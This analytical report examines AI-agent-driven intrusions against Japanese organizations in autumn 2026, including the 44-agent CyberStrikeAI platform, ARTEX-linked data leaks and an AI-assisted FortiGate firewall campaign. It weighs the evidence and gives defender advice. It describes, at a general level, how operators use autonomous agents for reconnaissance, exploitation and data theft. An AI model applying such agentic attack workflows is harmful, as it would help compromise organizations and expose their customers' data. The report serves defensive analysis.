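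None of this shows that somebody was supervising. Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it had banned for misuse that cyberattacks are becoming more autonomous, so it would not be very surprising if an operator let 44 agents work through the night in October 2026. The logs and command histories on the server might settle whether anyone was supervising. Commands typed in the middle of a run, or regular pauses before the riskier stages, would suggest that someone was, while many hours of attacks on one organization after another without any input would suggest that the operator had left. TrendAI may have looked for such patterns, but neither The Hacker News nor TECH+ mentions any. The most plausible guess is that the operator picked the region, started the platform, left it alone for long stretches and came back to read the reports.

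## What happened to the 19 organizations

During a short period in October 2026, the CyberStrikeAI platform checked at least 19 identifiable organizations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The Hacker News reports that the operator also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and that TrendAI doesn't know whether the attacks reached other regions. The organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong may be among the 19, or the operator may have listed them as targets that the platform never checked.

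The Hacker News article of October 27 does not name the 19 organizations, mention their industries or quote any of them, so its readers cannot ask them what happened.

### From a target list to a theft

TECH+ gives 19 only as the number of organizations whose weaknesses the platform checked. That is not a count of organizations that were breached or had data stolen, because an attacker can list a target without contacting its systems, probe it without getting in, or get in without taking anything. Headlines tend to merge these outcomes. The TECH+ headline, for example, describes 44 AI agents automating attacks on Japanese organizations "from reconnaissance to information theft" (in translation).

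TrendAI found target lists on the attack servers, but the press accounts don't give the length of the CyberStrikeAI operator's list. It could include many more than 19 organizations. Being on a list doesn't harm an organization, and the organization can't detect it. In the study's case of limited AI use, for example, the "discovery lists" with organizations from five countries show where the operator had found WebLogic servers, but don't show that the operator attacked all of them.

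TrendAI reports that the 19 organizations were probed. The Hacker News quotes the company as saying that they "were subjected to validation activity", but does not quote it on what the checks found. A check can find that a suspected weakness doesn't exist, so the attacker may have ruled out the weaknesses it suspected at some of the 19. A probe may leave only a few odd requests in an organization's web server log, among the many that any public server receives.

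The press accounts don't report that the CyberStrikeAI operator got inside any of the 19 organizations. Evidence of entry can remain on an attacker's server, however. *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026), by Japan's JPCERT/CC, describes several attack servers. On one of them, investigators found traces of attempts to get around security software, along with a web shell (a small program for controlling a web server remotely) that they believe the attacker had placed inside a target's network. JPCERT/CC concluded that this attacker was trying to get into internal networks, and noted that the server had no direct connection to the autumn's run of data leaks.

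The accounts don't report any data loss among the 19 either.

The boundary between probing and theft is less clear than these categories suggest. If a company has left a configuration file readable on the public internet, the simplest way to check this is to open the file, which also gives the attacker any password in it. This may matter for the CyberStrikeAI case because the platform's reports came with an index of evidence, and evidence of a weakness can be a piece of the victim's data. The Hacker News doesn't describe the evidence.

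### Whether the platform stole anything

A workflow with a stage for stealing data shows that the operator was prepared to steal it, but documenting an actual theft requires further evidence, such as a victim's files on the attacker's server, a record of a large transfer, or a statement from the victim.

There is some reason to think TrendAI saw no clear theft. The same study describes the theft from a map server in its AI-assisted case in detail, including the types of records taken. If the researchers had found comparable files in the CyberStrikeAI environment, they would probably have reported them too, since a theft by 44 AI agents would have been the study's most striking finding.

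But there are other explanations. The operator could have moved stolen files to another machine or deleted them, or TrendAI could have held back details to protect a victim. The October activity was also at most about three weeks old when TrendAI published on October 23, so the operator may not yet have used what the platform had found.

### ARTEX and the leaks of autumn 2026

Many Japanese companies did lose data that autumn. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, published on October 13, reported that more than 68 million personal records had potentially been exposed over the previous two weeks. The number actually copied may have been lower, because a company that finds an intruder in a database often can't tell how many records were taken and announces the largest possible number.

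Investigators have connected these leaks to the AI tool ARTEX. The best account comes from the Japanese security firm GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ, which wrote in its October 19 report that the ARTEX server it examined had targeted about 20 Japanese companies and almost nobody outside Japan. Nine of the companies ran sites in the same industry.

The firm also listed, by industry, the main targets of the six other servers it had found:

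- digital gifts and retail distribution
- education, gifts and printing
- loyalty points, gifts and marketing
- insurance and finance
- e-commerce, media and logistics
- e-commerce

Gifts appear in three of the six lists. Thieves can spend or resell digital gift codes and loyalty points, and online shops hold large customer databases, so these attackers were probably after money, though the firm doesn't draw that conclusion. The firm infers that the attackers run campaigns against one country and industry at a time, with a separate server for each campaign.

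Eight of the Japanese companies that the firm had confirmed as targets had already announced data leaks in September or October. The attacks' success rate can't be calculated from this, because the eight come from all seven servers and the firm doesn't give the total number of targets. The rate would be 40 percent if the 20 were the only targets, but about 6 percent if each server had 20 targets of its own. It may also be higher than the announcements suggest, since some companies may not have noticed a leak or finished investigating it.

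The firm takes the eight leaks as a sign that a single group caused several breaches. That's plausible, but the published evidence doesn't fully support it. A company on one attacker's list could have lost its data to another, especially when so many attackers were active. The firm also reports that the six additional servers used AI and had similar targets, but not that they ran ARTEX. It may well have stronger evidence in the breached companies' logs, and it passed its findings to law enforcement.

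The evidence of theft is more direct for South Korea. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a campaign against financial institutions "that resulted in exfiltrated data". The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX and large language models to breach multiple institutions between late September and early October.

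TrendAI described its three cases as distinct from the published ARTEX attacks, so the eight leaks in the ARTEX attacks aren't evidence of leaks at the 19 organizations. The ARTEX server in Japan and the CyberStrikeAI server are easy to confuse because the reports on them came out in the same week of October, both involve an AI penetration testing tool, and the number of targets is similar (about 20 Japanese companies for ARTEX and 19 organizations, mostly Japanese, for CyberStrikeAI).

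None of these accounts links a disclosed breach to CyberStrikeAI. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ doesn't mention the tool, and The Hacker News and TECH+ don't connect TrendAI's 19 organizations with any company that announced a leak. The dates also make a connection with the earlier announcements unlikely, because an attack in October can't have caused a leak announced in September.

A later leak could still be connected to the attacks on the 19 organizations. Two attackers can target the same company, so one of the 19 could also be on an ARTEX list, and a company that lost data in October might not find out for months. Someone with the names of the 19 could compare them with the announcements, but the press accounts don't name them.

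### JPCERT/CC's thousand suspected servers

JPCERT/CC issued an alert about the series of leaks on October 8. A week later, it reported that attackers had used AI to scan for known weaknesses and to attack through APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Some had taken apart Android apps to find the APIs the apps used. JPCERT/CC found several servers used by the attackers, who had also used them to attack services meant for users outside Japan.

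The closest match to TrendAI's case came on October 23, the day TrendAI published. 春夏冬 (2026), in *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起*, reports that JPCERT/CC added attempts to misuse AI penetration testing platforms "such as Cairn" to its alert that day as a fifth type of attack. The attackers looked for weaknesses in public web applications, tried to exploit them, and also targeted servers that distribute software updates. The wording could include CyberStrikeAI, but 春夏冬 names only Cairn. The alert describes attempts, so evidence of a break-in is still missing.

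JPCERT/CC worked with security companies abroad on its November count, which found about 1,000 suspected servers, of which 600 to 700 were tracked. The Straits Times reports that most of the servers hosted AI-powered platforms such as ARTEX, and that they seemed to be used to search for weaknesses and to try to steal configuration files. One server contained traces of a programming tool from Anthropic.

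The Straits Times' report doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI or break down the servers by tool. If "most" servers hosted platforms of this kind, CyberStrikeAI could account for some or none of them. It's also unclear whether TrendAI's server is one of the 1,000.

The figure of 1,000 counts servers, not attackers or victims. One operator can rent many servers, as GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ believes the attackers in its investigation did. Multiplying 1,000 by the 20 targets on one ARTEX server wouldn't give a sound estimate of victims, because that server may be unusual and different servers may list the same companies. JPCERT/CC treats the servers as suspected bases for attacks, so some may be harmless.

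Hundreds of suspected servers were active in the same weeks, so if a Japanese company finds signs of an AI-driven probe in its October logs, the timing alone is little reason to assume that the CyberStrikeAI operator was responsible.

### Who ran the October operation

TrendAI has not publicly identified the operator, and it has no evidence that the same operator was behind its three cases. Their methods differ considerably, which suggests different people, though they could all belong to one group.

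The main public clue is the Chinese-language features that TECH+ mentions in a heading about all three attacks. The Chinese text may have come with the tool. An AI model may also have written it, since models can produce Chinese notes and code comments that the user didn't ask for. Or the operator may have typed it in commands, file names or instructions to the agents.

Only text that the operator typed is good evidence about the operator, and it is evidence at most of the language they used. It doesn't establish their nationality, location or employer, and a careful attacker can plant it.

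All three cases have Chinese features, which makes it somewhat more likely that Chinese speakers were involved. The Chinese text in one case could have come with CyberStrikeAI, but the other two attacks aren't reported to have used it. The features don't show whether the attacks were carried out by one group or by three unrelated Chinese speakers, and they don't connect the operation to the Chinese government or to the tool's developer.

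In the South Korean case, investigators had much more evidence but were still unsure who the attacker was. *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found personal details linked to the suspected attacker, who may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province and who used ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude Code. Those details are far more specific than a language, but *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link, and the company kept the word "unknown" in the title of its own account.

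Three weeks later, CrowdStrike found an espionage group using ARTEX, so a bank thief and a spy may use the same penetration testing tool within weeks of each other. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on multiple high-value targets with ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial language model.

The choice of targets could help to separate those motives. The industries on the Japanese servers suggest a financial motive, whereas a list of ministries and defense suppliers would suggest espionage. For the CyberStrikeAI operation, the press accounts give only the locations of Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and either kind of attacker could have reasons to choose all three. If TrendAI published the industries of the 19 organizations, even without their names, outsiders could make a better guess at what the operator wanted.

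## Whether AI changed the attacks or only their number

TrendAI's researchers think AI has given attackers more hands but no new ways in. The Hacker News quotes them as saying that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors" and that what has changed is "the ability to try thousands at once". Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Attackers still enter through outdated systems on the public internet and faulty settings.
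2. AI agents let one operator try far more targets than before.
3. So the number of attempts has changed, while the kinds of weakness have not.
4. So closing known weaknesses still works.

An increase in the number of attacks can matter a great deal even if the method stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of a country's 100,000 companies have a server with its default password. An attacker with time to try 500 companies at random gets into about five, and each company with the default password has a 1-in-200 chance of being breached. An attacker who can try every company gets into all 1,000. Both attackers exploit the same weakness, and changing the password stops either one from getting in this way.

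The last step of the argument is weaker for large organizations. A company that secures 99 percent of its 300 internet-facing systems still has three open. Those three were fairly safe when attackers tried only a few systems, but not from an attacker who tries them all. Closing most but not all known weaknesses therefore protects a large organization less than it used to.

TrendAI's evidence about how attackers get in comes mainly from its two human-led cases, because the press accounts don't name the weaknesses that the CyberStrikeAI platform looked for. AI did the most in the CyberStrikeAI case, but that case has the least public evidence of old, familiar weaknesses.

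THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers other research, released around the Black Hat security conference in August, which also found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the known methods. TrendAI's conclusion is also close to what its parent company, Trend Micro, had expected. *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats*, Trend Micro's predictions for 2026, described modern attacks as defined by their capacity to scale and automate rather than by individual tools or tactics. Data from three servers isn't enough to tell whether the forecast was good or the researchers' expectations influenced what they found.

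### The FortiGate campaign

The campaign that first led Team Cymru to CyberStrikeAI is the best test of the argument. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026, or about 15 a day. Amazon published its account on February 20, two days after the last activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026).

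Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the FortiGate software. The firewalls had management pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. These are old mistakes, and this is the kind of entry to expect if TrendAI's argument is right.

Amazon rated the attacker's technical skill as low to medium. The attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, could run standard tools but struggled to repair a failed attack or improvise. The attacker made up for some of this by using at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write software. Amazon believes that an operation of this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

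The attacker did badly against better-defended targets and usually moved on to easier ones. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because victims had installed updates or closed off the vulnerable services, and the final assessment of one confirmed victim described its key systems as "well-protected". The campaign still did serious damage elsewhere. The attacker copied complete password databases from some organizations and targeted backup systems, which is often a step toward ransomware.

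All of this fits TrendAI's argument, including the claim that basic defenses still work, but it shows only that they worked against a weak attacker using the AI of early 2026. A skilled operator with the same tools might not have given up, and models have improved since. Defenses that make an attacker move on also protect an organization only while there are easier targets.

The campaign is weaker evidence about CyberStrikeAI itself. AWS doesn't mention the tool. Team Cymru found it on one of the attacker's servers but last saw it there on January 30, while Amazon recorded attacks from that server until February 18. The attacker may have relied on CyberStrikeAI for part of the campaign or only tried it out, so it would be a mistake to credit the tool with compromising 600 firewalls.

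### Japan's language barrier

News On Japan headlined its October 13 article on the leaks with a different explanation, that AI has broken Japan's language barrier. On this view, the difficulty of Japanese used to keep many foreign criminals away, and AI has taken that protection from Japanese organizations in particular. If so, AI has changed more than the number of attacks.

Language matters most when an attacker has to deceive people, as with the fake Japanese login pages that CyberStrikeAI could generate. It also matters after a break-in, when an intruder has to work out which of several thousand Japanese files are worth stealing.

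But the language barrier had never done much to protect against weaknesses such as a default password, which makes a server as easy to enter in Japan as in the United States. The weaknesses TrendAI cites are of this kind, as are most of the ones JPCERT/CC described during the autumn's leaks, when attackers scanned for known flaws and attacked the interfaces between programs.

AI models could write good Japanese well before 2026, so that ability alone can't explain why so many leaks came in one autumn.

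A simpler explanation is that many Japanese systems were easy to break into. News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* reports that the hacking group Qilin called Japan "one of the countries with the weakest computer security in the world". This is weak evidence, because a hacking group has its own reasons for insulting its victims, but it is consistent with TrendAI's account.

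The language argument is strongest for fraud. Fake login pages are an old trick and hardly a new kind of weakness worldwide. But pages in fluent Japanese are a new exposure for a Japanese company whose staff have learned to distrust bad Japanese, and updating its servers won't help.

### Less time to repair, less skill to attack

When a software maker releases a fix, it also alerts attackers to the flaw, so customers need to install the fix before attackers can exploit it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a company installs every fix within 14 days. The company is always protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the same company is exposed for up to 11 days each time, even though the flaws are of a familiar kind and the fixes still work.

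Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), a review of the first half of the year published in August, says automated attacks at "machine speed" (in translation) are already a reality. In *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time*, Townsend (2026) reports a similar view from IBM's Steve Wallin, who says the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks make both prevention and recovery more urgent. Both companies sell security, but the point about the race doesn't depend on trusting them. Speed also gives defenders less time to notice an attacker who is already inside, as in Unit 42's ten-hour intrusion.

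This objection adds a condition to TrendAI's argument. Closing known weaknesses still works if the organization closes them fast enough. The condition matters little for default passwords and abandoned servers, which may have been open for years and will still be open to an attacker who takes a month to arrive.

Another objection, that AI lets less skilled people attack, mostly supports TrendAI, because the number of attempts rises if more people can attack and each of them can attack more targets. Team Cymru expects tools like CyberStrikeAI to "significantly lower the barrier to entry", and Amazon's attacker got further with AI than their own skill would have taken them.

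Cheaper attacks also make smaller companies worth attacking, including many that relied on being too small to interest attackers. If a break-in takes $5,000 of skilled labor and a small shop's customer list sells for $500, attacking the shop loses money. If agents can do the work for $50, the attack becomes profitable. ITPro's *Trend Micro issues warning over rise of 'vibe crime'* reports a similar prediction, that automated phishing, fraud and exploitation of breaches will run continuously in the background.

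### Flaws that nobody knows about yet

Everything so far concerns known weaknesses, but AI models can now find new ones. Computer Weekly (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as able to find and exploit thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities with little human guidance. These are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so organizations have no fix to install. If attackers regularly used such flaws, the claim that they still enter through outdated systems and faulty settings would be false, and closing known weaknesses would no longer be enough.

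In July, TrendAI reported changes in the quality of attacks as well as their number. It said that generative AI was "sharpening nation-state exploits" and that states had used AI in more stages of their intrusions than in any earlier half-year it had tracked.

The best reply is that TrendAI's October argument is about what attackers have been doing, not what the most capable models could do for them. An attacker who can get in with a default password doesn't need an unknown flaw. Using one also risks revealing it, since a defender who notices the attack can report the flaw and get it fixed. Attackers therefore have a good reason to save an unknown flaw for an important target instead of using it on hundreds of firewalls around the world.

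Defenders also got early access to the strongest models. Jiji Press' *Trend Micro to Use Mythos for Cyber Defense Services* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned in June to give about 150 more companies and organizations access to Mythos. Trend Micro said it would use the model to find and fix flaws quickly. This advantage lasts only until attackers get a model of similar ability, and a fix protects only those who install it. TrendAI doesn't know which models its three attackers used, so its study can't show how close they were to having such a model.

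The evidence is also biased, because studies of attack servers will tend to find familiar weaknesses even if some attackers now exploit unknown ones. Investigators can look up a known flaw in a public catalog, but they may not recognize an attack on an unknown one.

A draft revision of the Japanese government's AI Basic Plan, released on June 19, called for better defenses against attacks that use high-performance AI and for inspections of key government systems, according to Computer Weekly. The Straits Times, in its report on JPCERT/CC's suspected servers, quotes the analyst Ken Sajo as warning that "more sophisticated attacks will increase in the future". TrendAI's account of how attackers get in is probably right for most of the attacks on Japan in 2026, but it would be risky to plan for 2028 on the assumption that it will still be right.

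### What agents add to ordinary scanning

Attackers could try thousands of targets at once before AI agents existed. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying default passwords, without using AI. Ordinary scanners have long been able to check huge numbers of addresses for known flaws and produce a report on each. TrendAI's phrase is misleading on this point, because attackers already had the ability it describes as new.

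Attackers lacked the labor to follow up on scans. Someone has to validate the results, work out how to use them and decide what to do next, which takes skilled people many hours. An agent can do some of this work because it can read an unfamiliar error message and try something else, where a script would stop. So TrendAI's other phrase, about AI increasing the attackers' "workforce", is more accurate.

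According to AWS, the AI services gave the FortiGate attacker technically accurate instructions, but the attacker struggled whenever the situation differed from the plan. An agent that ran the steps itself, detected failures and revised the plan might have removed much of that difficulty.

An operator could run many copies of one capable agent instead of dividing the work among 44 specialized ones. The press accounts include no measurements of whether the specialized roles helped.

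The published facts also don't show whether the attacks required agents or only an ordinary scanner. A small human team could have managed the platform's checks on 19 organizations if they were spread over three weeks, at about one organization a day. If the checks all happened in one afternoon, a team couldn't have kept up, but a scanner could. The figure of 600 firewalls isn't evidence of agents either, since Mirai reached far more devices with much simpler software.

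A log showing that the platform chose its own next step would help show whether AI changed the attacks, and TrendAI may have one. An experiment would also help. Researchers could run a scanner, a single agent and a team of specialized agents against the same test network, then count the real weaknesses each confirms and the hours of human work each needs. If the team confirmed no more than the scanner, the extra agents would be adding little real labor. If it beat the scanner but only matched the single agent, the benefit would come from using AI rather than from dividing the work among agents.

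### Advice to defenders

TrendAI's argument leads to the fairly routine advice to find old systems that are still on the public internet, update them or switch them off, and correct bad settings. After the FortiGate campaign, AWS gave much the same advice in more detail and added measures against attackers who have already got in. The table lists these measures, and two that Trend Micro promotes, with the assumption behind each.

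| Measure | Who promotes it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep management pages off the public internet and install updates | AWS | Attackers enter through known weaknesses |
| Replace default and reused passwords, and require a second proof of identity at login | AWS | Attackers enter with weak or stolen passwords |
| Search continually for exposed systems | TrendAI, as a service | Attackers try so many targets that they will find a forgotten one |
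| Respond at "machine speed" | Trend Micro | Attacks move faster than people can react |
| Divide up the network, watch for unusual behavior and isolate backups | AWS | Some attackers will get in anyway |

The last row matters most if unknown flaws become easy to find, because isolated backups help no matter how the attacker got in. An organization that doubts TrendAI's account of how attackers enter has reason to put more of its effort there. AWS also advises watching for odd behavior, such as logins from unexpected places, rather than relying on lists of known malicious files and addresses. The attacker used tools that legitimate security testers also use, so finding one of them is weak evidence of an attack.

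The case for machine-speed defense depends on how fast attacks are, but TrendAI's argument about unlocked doors does not. If TrendAI is right, many companies would gain more from changing their passwords, which is free, than from buying faster detection.

Trend Micro has a commercial interest in the advice, and so does Amazon, which recommends several AWS security products. On October 12, TrendAI (2026) warned about the surge in incidents in Japan, and the study of the three attacks followed on October 23. *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供* (クラウド Watch, 2026) reports that six days later, TrendAI and two Sompo companies announced that Sompo Japan's cyber-insurance customers would get attack surface management from December 1. This means searching for the systems that an organization exposes to the internet, much as an attacker would during reconnaissance. The service follows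 closely from TrendAI's argument, which benefits TrendAI, but Sompo Japan has some reason to choose a service that works because an insurer pays when its customers have a breach.

On October 19, between the warning and the study, Trend Micro (2026) announced an initiative of up to 10 billion yen to strengthen the security of Japanese organizations. *Trend Micro Proposes Up to ¥10 Billion in Cybersecurity Credits for Japan* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes it as licensing credits for the company's own platform, with technical support for critical infrastructure and supply-chain businesses. Trend Micro had not yet announced who would be eligible or how much each organization could get. *トレンドマイクロ、国内企業に最大100億円相当のセキュリティ支援* (三村, 2026) adds that smaller companies could try the service free for 60 days and individuals could use an anti-scam product free for 90 days.

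The 10 billion yen is therefore mostly the value Trend Micro puts on its own products. An extra software license costs its maker very little, and some of the organizations that accept one will become paying customers. The offer could still do some good, especially for a small manufacturer that has never checked what it exposes to the internet. But the credits and free trials run out, and a company that uses them only to find its weaknesses still has to fix those weaknesses.

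The timing of the announcements looks like marketing, though the leaks were also in the news in October and customers were asking for help. Trend Micro (2026) reported 9 percent growth in net sales for the third quarter, but that quarter ended before the October announcements, so the figure can't show whether they increased sales.
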